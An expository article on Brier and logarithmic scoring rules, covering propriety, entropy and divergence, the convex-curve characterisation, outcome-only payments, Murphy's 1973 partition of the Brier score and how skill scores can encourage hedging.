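# Brier and logarithmic scoring rules, and why their expected scores favour easier-to-predict outcomes

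## How the two rules score a forecast, and why certainty scores better

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check weather forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe. The two best known are the logarithmic score and the Brier (or quadratic) score, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Under both rules, a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes, and that expected score is better for events that are easier to predict.

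Two forecasters each know and report the true probability of an event. One reports 50% for a fair coin landing heads, and the other reports 99% for an event with a 99% chance of happening. The Brier score is minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The coin forecaster always gets −0.25. The other gets −0.0001 if the event happens and −0.9801 if it does not, for an expected score of −0.0099. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The coin forecaster always gets −0.693. The other gets −0.010 if the event happens and −4.605 if it does not, for an expected score of −0.056.

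Neither forecaster has lied or made a mistake, but the second has a much better expected score. She can still score far worse than the coin forecaster on a single unlucky occasion.

### The rules and what makes them proper

Write r for the reported probability and y for the outcome (1 or 0). For a yes-or-no event the rules are:

Brier score = −(r − y)²

Logarithmic score = ln r if the event happens, ln(1 − r) if it does not

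In this form, higher scores are better and zero is the best possible score. Papers differ on the sign. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, while Waghmare and Ziegel treat them as penalties and report that most recent work does the same. A Brier or logarithmic loss is the score without its minus sign, so a lower loss is better.

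Brier's original formula gives twice the score of the modern yes-or-no version because it adds up the squared gaps over all categories. With two categories, rain and no rain, the same gap is counted twice. His score therefore runs from 0 to 2, while today's Brier loss runs from 0 to 1. The constant factor doesn't change what a forecaster should report, but it matters when comparing figures from different papers.

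A rule is *proper* if honest reporting maximises the expected score, and *strictly proper* if only honest reporting does. Many reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of absolute loss, the distance between report and outcome. If the true probability is p, the expected absolute loss of a report r is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in r, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. If p is 0.7, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.42 and a report of 100% has an expected loss of 0.30, so the forecaster has no reason to report 70%.

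The zero-one loss, which depends only on whether the outcome the forecaster rated most likely happened, is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can forecast 60% or 95% and get the same score.

The p in the definition can be read as either the forecaster's belief or the true long-run frequency, and the algebra is the same either way. Propriety is about honesty on the first reading and accuracy on the second, because when two honest forecasters predict the same series of events, the one whose belief matches the frequency ends up with the better average score under a strictly proper rule.

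### Entropy and divergence

Suppose the event has probability p and the forecaster reports r. The Brier loss is (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. Its average is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

where the last step adds and subtracts p². Turning the sign round gives the first identity:

**Expected Brier score = −p(1 − p) − (r − p)²**

The report r appears only in the second term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. The honest report therefore has a higher expected score than any other, so the rule is strictly proper. The first term is the expected score when r = p. It is lowest at p = ½ and rises to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome. Because the outcome can only be 0 or 1, any probability in between must differ from it.

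For the logarithmic rule, the expected score of report r is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Adding and subtracting the score of the honest report splits this into two parts as well:

**Expected logarithmic score = −H(p) − KL(p, r)**

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

KL(p, r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

H(p) is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory of how uncertain an outcome is. KL(p, r) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reported probability r is from the true probability p. It is never negative because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this inequality to r/p and (1 − r)/(1 − p) shows that minus the divergence is at most (r − p) + (p − r) = 0. As before, only r = p gives the best expected score, and the forecaster's report cannot change the remaining term, H(p).

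Under any proper rule, Waghmare and Ziegel divide the expected loss into *entropy* and *divergence*. Entropy is the expected loss from reporting honestly, and divergence is the extra expected loss from reporting something else. For a yes-or-no event where the honest report is p and the actual report is r, the Brier rule has entropy p(1 − p) and divergence (r − p)². The expected score of an honest report, G(p), is minus the entropy and is convex in p for every proper rule.

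There is a trap in the older terminology. Gneiting and Raftery call G itself the entropy function, without the change of sign, and their passage on yes-or-no events prints the Brier version as 2p(1 − p) although their general formula gives −2p(1 − p). (The 2 is Brier's doubling again.)

Machine-learning researchers use the same split to separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) identifies the entropy with "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from the process that produces the data, and the divergence with "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from the learner's incomplete knowledge. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

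The worked example in Brier's paper illustrates the identity, although he did not write it out. It rained on three of his ten occasions. On his doubled scale, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.44. Halved, these scores are 0.21, which is the entropy (0.3 × 0.7), and 0.22, which adds the squared error (0.1² = 0.01). The actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.19, or about 0.095 when halved.

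The table gives the expected loss of a perfectly informed, honest forecaster. The loss is the same for p and 1 − p, so an event with a 1% chance is as easy to predict as one with a 99% chance.

| True probability p | Expected Brier loss, p(1 − p) | Expected logarithmic loss, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

The Brier loss falls by a factor of about 25 between the coin and the 99% event, and the logarithmic loss falls by a factor of about 12. The logarithmic loss falls more slowly because its penalty for a surprise keeps growing as the forecaster becomes more confident. If the chance of a surprise is a small number ε, the expected Brier loss is roughly ε, and the expected logarithmic loss is roughly ε(1 + ln(1/ε)).

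Entropy usually adds more to the expected loss than forecasting error does, at least for errors of moderate size. Hoessly (2025), in the preprint of *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, compares the two directly. An error of 0.1 in the forecast adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, whatever the true probability. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecast is perfect in both cases, the expected loss rises by 0.07, seven times as much.

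Populations with the same overall event frequency can also differ in entropy. Hoessly (2026), in the journal version of *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, describes three populations in each of which half the cases have the event. If every case has a true probability of ½, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she expects one-sixth, about 0.167. If half the cases are certain to have the event and the other half certain not to, she expects zero. Random errors of up to 0.1 in either direction would raise the expected loss in the second population only to 0.17, so a forecaster who makes them there still expects a lower loss than a perfect forecaster in the first population. A perfect forecaster need not have zero loss, because correctly reporting a probability strictly between 0 and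 1 always incurs some loss.

Under the Brier rule, an error of 0.1 adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the true probability. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0.4 for a fair coin adds 0.020, while reporting 0.89 for a 99% event adds 0.081, and the addition for an error of this size grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0 or 1. Hoessly compares two bad forecasts, 0% and 25%, for an event with a 10% chance. Their expected Brier losses are 0.10 and 0.1125, so the forecast of 0% scores better. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecast of 25% has an expected loss of about 0.40, but the forecast of 0% has an infinite one, because there is a 10% chance that the event happens and the loss depends on the logarithm of zero. Many people would prefer the logarithmic rule here, though under it a single overconfident forecast of 0% can outweigh any number of good forecasts.

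### More than two outcomes

Both identities carry over to a variable with K possible outcomes. The forecaster now reports a list of probabilities r₁, …, r_K that add up to 1, and the true probabilities are p₁, …, p_K. The logarithmic score is still the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and its entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. For the Brier rule one goes back to Brier's original sum over categories. Each category is a yes-or-no event of its own with expected loss pₖ(1 − pₖ) + (rₖ − pₖ)², and adding these up gives

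Expected summed Brier loss = (1 − Σ pₖ²) + Σ (rₖ − pₖ)²

The first part is the quadratic entropy, called the Gini impurity in machine learning. Hofman and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a guess drawn at random from the true distribution is wrong. With two outcomes it equals 2p(1 − p), twice the figure in the table.

If all K outcomes are equally likely, an honest forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is ln K and their expected summed Brier loss is 1 − 1/K. For ten outcomes these are 2.303 and 0.9, and for a thousand they are 6.908 and 0.999. The expected logarithmic loss grows without limit as K increases, but the expected Brier loss can never exceed 1 because it equals the probability of a wrong guess. Most of its possible increase has already occurred at ten outcomes.

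For yes-or-no events the two rules always agree on which of two events is easier, since both entropies fall steadily as p moves away from ½. With more outcomes they can disagree. Compare a fair coin, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and a variable with one favourite and three outsiders, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1):

| Distribution | Shannon entropy | Quadratic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.50 |
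| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.940 | 0.48 |

An honest forecaster expects a better score on the coin than on the four-way variable under the logarithmic rule, but a slightly worse one under the Brier rule.

The two rules disagree because of the three outsiders. If the outsiders are combined into one outcome, the second variable becomes a 70–30 event, which is easier to predict than a coin toss under both rules (0.611 against 0.693 for Shannon entropy, 0.42 against 0.50 for quadratic entropy). Splitting the 30% into three equal parts adds the entropy of a fair three-way choice, multiplied by a weight. For Shannon entropy, the three-way choice has entropy ln 3, about 1.099, and the weight is 0.3, the chance that the favourite fails. This adds 0.330 and brings the total to 0.941, well above the coin's 0.693. For quadratic entropy, the three-way choice has entropy 2/3 and the weight is 0.3², which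 adds only 0.06 and leaves the total at 0.48, still below the coin's 0.50. Uncertainty among unlikely outcomes therefore counts for much less under the Brier rule.

So a ranking of variables by difficulty depends on the scoring rule used. Hofman and colleagues found that this matters in selective prediction, where a model answers some cases and abstains on those with the highest measured uncertainty. They argue that the uncertainty measure should come from the same loss used to grade the model's answers.

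## The first theory, 1950 to 1971: events that nobody involved can influence

The first people to write about scoring rules wanted forecasters to report what they really thought about a single event, usually tomorrow's weather. They were not worried that forecasters would do better on easy events. By 1971 they had worked out which formulas, called proper rules, encourage honest reports. Each proper rule corresponds to a convex curve G(p), the expected score of an honest report. This convexity gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but it also makes expected scores better for some events than for others.

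### What four authors wanted from a score

Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel put it, and he showed that the quadratic rule gives a forecaster reason to state his most accurate probability. I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic rule two years later, in a paper on rational decisions. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general concept of a proper scoring rule to a single page of that paper, while Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with first stating it clearly, in 1956. The word "proper" apparently dates only from 1968, when Winkler and Murphy used it.

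In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the problem behind his 1956 paper, *Measures of the value of information*. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he announced and the weather that followed. Her business receives a payoff a(i, j) when she takes action i in weather j. Before forecasting, the weatherman can perform experiments at his own expense. The client wants him to report what he believes and to perform the experiments that she would perform herself if she faced his costs.

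In this set-up the client's action changes what she earns in each kind of weather, and the experiments change what the weatherman knows, but neither the client nor the weatherman can change the weather. The definition of a proper rule contains the same assumption, because it compares different reports while holding the probability of the event fixed. The assumption hardly needed defending because weather was the standard example.

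McCarthy's solution was to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather, at the odds that held before any experiment. For example, a farmer can pay 3 to protect her crop against frost, and she loses 10 if frost strikes an unprotected crop. The chance of frost is 0.3, so protecting and not protecting both cost her 3 on average. An experiment would move the chance to 0.6 or to 0, with equal probability. At 0.6 she would pay 3 to protect the crop, and at 0 she would pay and lose nothing. Her average loss falls from 3 to 1.5, so the experiment is worth 1.5 to her. If the weatherman owns the business, these gains and losses are his, so he will perform the experiment whenever it costs him less than 1.5. He also has no reason to misreport, because he bears the cost of any wrong decision based on his forecast.

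A side bet that pays him 7 if there is frost and costs him 3 if there is none is worth nothing on average at a 0.3 chance of frost, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. After the experiment the bet is worth +3 or −3 with equal probability, which also averages to zero, so with the bet added the experiment is still worth 1.5 to him. The bet does change his risk. If he learns nothing and leaves the crop alone, he loses 3 with frost (−10 + 7) or without it, and a fixed fee can cover that loss.

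In the letter, McCarthy said that Gleason, a mathematician, had found an error in the paper that affected the case of just two possible weather outcomes, and admitted that he never understood exactly what the problem was. The frost example has two outcomes, but readers can check its arithmetic directly. McCarthy also noted that motivating people by selling them the business fails if the buyer cannot afford it. He treated outcomes that depend on a contractor's own efforts as a separate and harder problem, for which he had conjectures but no theorems.

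Savage came to scoring rules from the foundations of statistics. He regarded a probability as one person's opinion, which a scoring rule could measure by giving that person something to lose. According to Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, Savage's 1971 paper grew out of at least ten years of discussion with Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician with a similar view of probability. Savage died on 1 November 1971, a month before the paper appeared. Nine of its ten sections formulate and characterise mathematically the rules that draw out a person's opinion as precisely as possible.

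### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The characterisation is easiest to see on a graph. For a fixed report r, the expected score is p times the score if the event happens plus (1 − p) times the score if it does not, where p is the true probability. Each possible report therefore has its own straight line when expected score is plotted against p. Under the Brier rule, the line for a report of 80% runs from −0.64 at p = 0 to −0.04 at p = 1.

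A forecaster who believes the probability is p picks the report whose line is highest at p. The best available expected scores therefore form the upper edge of all the lines. Because the lines are straight, this edge is always convex, which means that a chord joining any two of its points never passes below it.

If the rule is proper, the honest report has the highest line at each p, so the upper edge of the lines is G(p). Each report's line touches this curve at the point where the report is true and never rises above it, so the line is a tangent. For the Brier rule, G falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = ½ and climbs back to 0 at p = 1. The line for 80% touches it at p = 0.8, at a height of −0.16. At p = ½ the line is at −0.34 and the curve is at −0.25. The gap of 0.09 is the divergence, (0.8 − 0.5)².

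The construction also runs in reverse. Draw any convex curve G, draw its tangent at r, and read off the height of the tangent at the two ends of the scale:

Score if the event happens = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

Score if it does not = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. The expected score of report r is then

**Expected score = G(r) + G′(r)(p − r)**

which is the equation of the tangent. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, so no report can beat the honest one, whose expected score is G(p). If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper. Putting in G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), whose slope is ln r − ln(1 − r), gives back the logarithmic rule: the first formula reduces to ln r and the second to ln(1 − r).

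So a rule is proper exactly when its scores are the tangents of a convex function, and strictly proper exactly when that function is strictly convex. Gneiting and Raftery prove this for forecasts of any kind of variable, with tangent planes replacing tangent lines when there are more than two outcomes. Their theorem has the mild condition that an honest forecaster's expected score is finite. With finitely many outcomes, this condition allows a score of minus infinity only when the forecaster gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred, so the logarithmic rule qualifies.

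Accounts of who deserves credit for the original theorem differ slightly. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, writes that McCarthy stated it and that Hendrickson and Buehler proved it fifteen years later. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, describe their contribution as using convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result.

Rules that are not strictly proper look different in the picture. When zero-one loss is turned into a score, the upper edge is a V, and all reports on the same side of 50% share one line. Because the farmer has only two actions, the edge for her business also has two straight stretches, which meet at 0.3. A weatherman who owned the business would have no reason to care whether the chance of frost was 0.4 or 0.9, since he would protect the crop in both cases. Under absolute loss, which is improper,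 all the lines cross at p = ½, and only the lines for 0% and 100% reach the upper edge at any other point.

We can also read the curve as a price list for bets. When a forecaster raises her report from r by a small amount dr, her score changes by (1 − r)G″(r)dr if the event happens and by −rG″(r)dr if it does not, where G″ is the curvature of G. This is the same as buying G″(r)dr tickets at a price of r each, where a ticket pays 1 if the event happens. A ticket is worth p to her on average, so she does best to keep buying while the price is below p and stop when it reaches p, which is the honest report.

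Under the Brier rule the curvature is 2 everywhere, so a forecaster who moves from 0% to 80% buys 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 tickets at an average price of 0.4, for a total of 0.64. If the event happens, she collects 1.6, a net gain of 0.96, and her score rises from −1, the score for a 0% report, to −0.04. If it does not happen, she collects nothing, and her score falls from 0 to −0.64.

The curvature can vary along the scale in any way that keeps it positive, so the family of strictly proper rules is very large. Savage singled out the Brier rule by requiring the divergence to stay the same when the report and the true probability are swapped. He showed that, for a yes-or-no event, the divergence must then be a multiple of (r − p)². The logarithmic rule does not meet this requirement. Under it, reporting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9 worsens the expected score by 0.226, while reporting 0.9 when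 the true probability is 0.6 worsens it by 0.311.

The tangent formula shows why. The cost of reporting r when the truth is p is G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r). Setting this equal to the same expression with r and p exchanged gives

G(p) − G(r) = ½(G′(r) + G′(p))(p − r)

The change in G between any two points therefore equals the distance between them times the average of the slopes at those points. This holds for every pair of points only if the slope G′ is linear, which makes G quadratic.

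### With the event fixed, easier events do no harm

The expected score of any report is G(p) minus the divergence, and G(p) is constant if p is fixed. A forecaster predicting a fair coin can therefore improve her expected score only by reducing the divergence, which is zero when she honestly reports 50%. Her expected score under the Brier rule is then −0.25. An honest forecast of a 99% event has an expected score of −0.0099, but if she reports 99% for the coin, she can expect −0.25 − 0.49², or about −0.49, almost twice the loss of an honest report.

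Comparing forecasters on a single event is safe for the same reason. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.6 and two forecasters report 0.6 and 0.8, their expected Brier scores are −0.24 and −0.28. Both scores include the −0.24 term, so the difference of 0.04 reflects only the second forecaster's error.

An honest forecaster usually has a stake in the outcome. The difference between her two possible scores is G′(p), the slope of the expected-score curve at her report. If she reports 80% under the Brier rule, she scores 0.6 more if the event happens than if it doesn't (−0.04 against −0.64). At 50% the slope is zero and she has no stake. This stake did not matter in the early theory, which dealt with events that forecasters cannot influence, such as rain.

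### No strictly proper rule is neutral between events

No rule can both keep forecasters honest and give every honest forecaster the same expected score, however hard the event is to predict. Equal expected scores would make G a level line, which is convex but not strictly convex, so by the theorem the rule could not be strictly proper. Every tangent to a level line is the line itself, so the forecaster would have the same expected score whatever they reported. A rule whose G is level only between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same fault within that range.

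The picture gives a slightly stronger result. At any probability strictly between 0 and 1, the tangent to G either slopes upward in one direction or is level. Under a strictly proper rule, G lies strictly above the tangent except at the point of contact. So on at least one side, every other event has a higher expected honest score. At p = 0.7 under the Brier rule, the tangent rises to the right, so every event with a probability above 0.7 has a higher expected honest score.

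A client can adjust the scoring rule so that two events with different probabilities have the same expected score, but not three, because a strictly convex curve can reach the same height at most twice. For example, she can equalise the coin and the 99% event by subtracting 0.49 from the forecaster's Brier score whenever the event happens. Both events then have an expected honest score of −0.495. Events with probabilities between these two have lower expected scores, with a minimum of about −0.555 at a probability of 0.745. An event that is certain not to happen still scores zero, so the spread between the best and worst expected scores more than doubles, from 0.25 to about 0.56.

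### Payments that depend only on the outcome

The charge of 0.49 belongs to a general class of adjustments, in which a client adds to the score any amount that depends on what happened but not on the forecast. The forecaster's report does not affect this amount, so the honest report remains the best one. Waghmare and Ziegel call such an addition "inconsequential" and treat rules that differ in this way as equivalent. They are right about the choice of report, but the addition does affect which events a forecaster would like to be asked about.

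The simplest case adds 1 to the Brier score if the event happens, so the score becomes y − (r − y)². The bonus is worth p on average, and

Expected score = −p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + p = p² − (r − p)²

The divergence has not changed. The expected honest score has gone from −p(1 − p) to p², which is lowest at p = 0 and rises all the way to p = 1. Events with probabilities of 1% and 99% are equally easy to predict and score equally well under the plain Brier rule. With the bonus, the first has an expected score of 0.0001 and the second 0.9801. An honest forecaster now does best on events that are likely to happen, and a near-impossible event is worse for her than a coin toss. (Developers have used this p² reward in training language models to state their confidence.)

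Adding b to the Brier score when the event happens moves the lowest point of G to (1 − b)/2, as long as b is between −1 and 1. For b outside that range, the curve rises or falls along its whole length. Adding b to the logarithmic score moves the lowest point of its curve to 1/(1 + eᵇ), which is about 0.27 when b is 1. No finite bonus can move it to 0 or 1, because the curve's slope is infinite at both ends.

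Forbes calls the forecast with the lowest expected score the *baseline* of a rule. He points out that the default baseline of the Brier and logarithmic rules is an even split between the outcomes, and shows how to move it to any forecast q by subtracting the score that a report of q would have received. A forecaster who reports q then scores exactly zero whatever happens, and an honest forecaster expects to score more than zero on any event whose probability differs from q. For the Brier rule, the honest forecaster's expected score becomes G(p) = (p − q)². With q = 0.2, the adjustment adds 0.64 to the score if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not.

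| Rule | G(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −p(1 − p) | −0.0099 | −0.25 | −0.0099 |
| Brier, plus 1 if the event happens | p² | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.9801 |
| Brier, plus 1 if it does not | (1 − p)² | 0.9801 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Brier with baseline 0.2 | (p − 0.2)² | 0.0361 | 0.09 | 0.6241 |

All four rules have the same divergence, so for any fixed event they give a forecaster the same incentive to be honest and the same penalty for each error. They differ completely in which events give a forecaster a good expected score. The entropy of an event therefore depends on the outcome-only payment as well as on the event. The familiar entropy curves peak at 50% because their payment treats "yes" and "no" alike.

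In terms of tickets, a payment that depends only on the outcome changes what a forecaster holds at the start but not the prices of the other tickets. Under the p² rule, a forecaster who reports 0% scores zero whether or not the event happens, and she buys tickets as she raises her report. Under the plain Brier rule, she starts out owing 1 if the event happens, as if she had already sold a ticket. McCarthy's side bet is also an outcome-only payment. He set it to be worth nothing at the prior probability, and in the frost example it also gave the uninformed weatherman the same result in both kinds of weather, as Forbes's baseline does.

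### The same curve gives forecasters a reason to learn

Convexity also rewards a forecaster for becoming better informed, which the client wants. Suppose she believes an event has a 50% chance, and a free signal would move her estimate to 80% or 20% with equal probability. Her expected Brier score is −0.25 without the signal and −0.16 after either result, a gain of 0.09. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score rises from −0.693 to −0.500.

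This works for every signal and every strictly proper rule. The forecaster's possible later beliefs must average to her present one, here ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5. Because G is strictly convex, its average over the later beliefs is higher than its value at the present belief, unless the signal tells her nothing. The gain is

Value of a signal = average of G(later belief) − G(present belief)

For the Brier rule, this equals the variance of the later belief. In the example, the belief moves up or down by 0.3, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09.

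Waghmare and Ziegel's proof that G is convex is an argument about information. (They work with losses, so their entropy is concave.) Suppose a coin toss decides which of two distributions an outcome will come from. One forecaster knows which distribution applies, and another has to issue a single forecast for the mixture. The second can never expect a better score than the first, who could always have issued the same forecast, and this inequality between their expected scores is the definition of convexity.

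Outcome-only payments do not change the value of a signal. They add a straight line to G, and the average of a straight line over the later beliefs equals its value at the present belief. Under the p² rule, the forecaster expects 0.25 without the signal and ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.34 with it, a gain of 0.09 as before. A client can therefore tilt the curve without weakening the forecaster's reason to learn, but flattening it would remove that reason, because a forecaster under a flat G gains nothing from any signal.

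So a forecaster can move along the same curve in two ways. One forecaster can expect −0.16 because she studied a hard event until she could say 80% or 20%, and another because someone asked her about an event that anybody would put at 80%. The client cannot tell from their scores alone which of them studied. When the event is fixed, this ambiguity does not matter to the client, because a forecaster can then raise G only by learning more about the event.

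When signals cost money, the size of the reward affects whether the forecaster buys them. At $100 per point of Brier score, the signal above is worth $9 to her, so she will not pay $12 for it. At $200 per point it is worth $18, so she will. The client can always get more effort by raising the reward, but the shape of the curve determines where on the scale that effort goes.

For a small signal, the gain is about half the curvature of G times the variance of the later belief. The Brier curve has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of the logarithmic curve is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for a coin toss and about 101 for an event with a probability of 1%. Under the Brier rule, a signal that moves a 1% forecast to 0% or 2% with equal probability is worth 0.0001, 900 times less than the signal about the coin. Under the logarithmic rule it is worth 0.0070, about 28 times less than the signal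 about the coin. A client who cares about the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk therefore gets much more effort for her money from the logarithmic rule.

McCarthy proposed deriving the best shape for G from the client's own decision. If the weatherman takes over the client's business, G is the value of the best action at each probability, apart from a fixed price and the side bet, and the weatherman gains from each experiment exactly what the client would have gained. For this to work, the client must know her payoffs in advance and have a decision that the forecast will determine, but many clients just want an accurate number.

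Neyman (2024) studies that case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* on precise forecasts, based on work with George Noarov and Matt Weinberg. The chapter defines an "incentivization index" for comparing proper rules by how well they encourage precision, and looks for the best rule under several measures of forecasting error. It then compares the common rules with these optimal ones and constructs polynomial rules that come close to the best possible index. All the rules considered are proper, so an expert who has stopped gathering evidence should make the same report under any of them, but they differ in how much evidence they encourage her to gather first.

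## Comparing forecasts of different events: weather forecasting from 1973

A forecaster who reports 90% for events that happen 99% of the time has an expected Brier loss of 0.018, of which 0.0099 is entropy and 0.0081 comes from her error. A perfect forecaster of coin flips has an expected loss of 0.25, almost fourteen times as much. Ranking the two by average loss therefore puts the worse forecaster first. The first forecaster would stay ahead even if she reported 51%, since her expected loss reaches 0.25 only when her report falls to 50%. The logarithmic rule gives the same wrong order, with expected losses of 0.127 and 0.693.

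Weather services face this problem whenever they compare forecasts for different places or seasons, because some weather is easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters predicted exactly the same set of situations.

### Murphy's partition

Nobody observes the true probability of rain on a given day, as Lai, Gross and Shen (2012) point out, so a weather service cannot simply subtract each day's entropy from a forecaster's loss. It can, however, group the days on which she made the same forecast and count how often it rained. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier loss into three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). A record of twenty days is enough to show how this works:

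| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| All | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Murphy's terms are:

- *Reliability*, the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency that followed it. Both gaps are 0.1 here, so the reliability term is 0.01. (The name is awkward, since a larger value means a less reliable forecaster.)
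- *Resolution*, the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency. Both gaps are 0.3, so resolution is 0.09.
- *Uncertainty*, the overall frequency times one minus itself, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

They combine as

**Average Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty**

or 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16.

An event's overall frequency is its *base rate*, which meteorologists call climatology. The uncertainty term is the Brier entropy of the sample's base rate. It equals the loss of a forecaster who reported 40% on all twenty days.

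The formula comes from applying the identity for the expected Brier loss to each group, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1² = 0.22 on the 80% days and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1² = 0.10 on the 20% days. The squared errors average to the reliability term. The entropies, 0.21 and 0.09, average to 0.15, which is 0.09 lower than the entropy of the base rate. This difference is the variance of the group frequencies, which is the resolution. Resolution is therefore the value of a signal under the Brier rule. Someone who knew only the base rate would say 40%, and learning which forecast she had issued would move them to 70% or 10%.

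The two forecasters at the start each make the same forecast every time, so their resolution is zero in the long run. The first has a reliability term of 0.0081 and an uncertainty term of 0.0099. The coin forecaster's loss of 0.25 is all uncertainty.

Zhu and Ebert, specialists in checking weather forecasts, note that a statistical correction can always repair reliability afterwards but cannot improve resolution. Replacing 80% with 70% and 20% with 10% in the example would cut the loss from 0.16 to 0.15. To reduce it further, the forecaster would have to get better at telling rainy days from dry ones.

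*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the partition from the Brier rule to proper scores in general. Under the logarithmic rule, the uncertainty term becomes the Shannon entropy of the base rate, and average Kullback-Leibler divergences replace the average squared gaps.

Resolution tends to come out too high in small samples. Randomly splitting the twenty days, eight of them rainy, into two groups of ten would give an average resolution of about 0.013, although the grouping would contain no information. If a forecaster gives a different number on each of the twenty days, each group contains only one day and its frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, and it looks as if recalibration could remove all her loss. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns more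 generally that a decomposition computed from a sample overestimates how good a score recalibration could achieve.

### Skill scores and hedging

To compare forecasters across places, meteorologists usually convert the loss into a skill score:

**Skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss ÷ reference loss)**

The reference is most often a constant forecast of the base rate. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast that scores the same as the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. In the twenty-day example, the skill is 1 − 0.16/0.24, or one-third. This equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty.

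The skill score correctly ranks the two forecasters from the opening example. The forecaster who reports 90% for 99% events has a skill of 1 − 0.018/0.0099 = −0.82. The coin forecaster has a skill of 0, even though her forecasts are perfect, because anyone who knows that the coin is fair could have made them.

However, dividing by the reference loss can undermine the incentive to be honest. If the reference loss is fixed in advance, dividing by it only rescales the Brier loss, so forecasters still do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. But if it depends on the outcome, dividing by it makes errors count more in some outcomes than in others. Subtracting an amount that depends only on the outcome doesn't affect the incentive.

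Murphy studied this problem in another 1973 paper, *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*. He found that two skill scores, one defined for individual forecasts and the other for a whole collection, were both improper. The first can encourage a great deal of hedging, or reporting something other than one's belief.

Suppose the base rate of rain is 20% and a forecaster believes that tomorrow's chance is 50%. Her employer divides her Brier loss each day by the loss a 20% forecast would have received, and her skill is one minus this ratio. The reference loss is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry, so a given Brier loss counts sixteen times as much on a dry day. If she reports 50%, her skill is 0.61 with rain and −5.25 without, for an average of −2.32. If she reports 6%, it is −0.38 with rain and 0.91 without, for an average of 0.26. The report that maximizes her expected skill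 is 1/17, just under 6%, even though she believes the chance is 50%.

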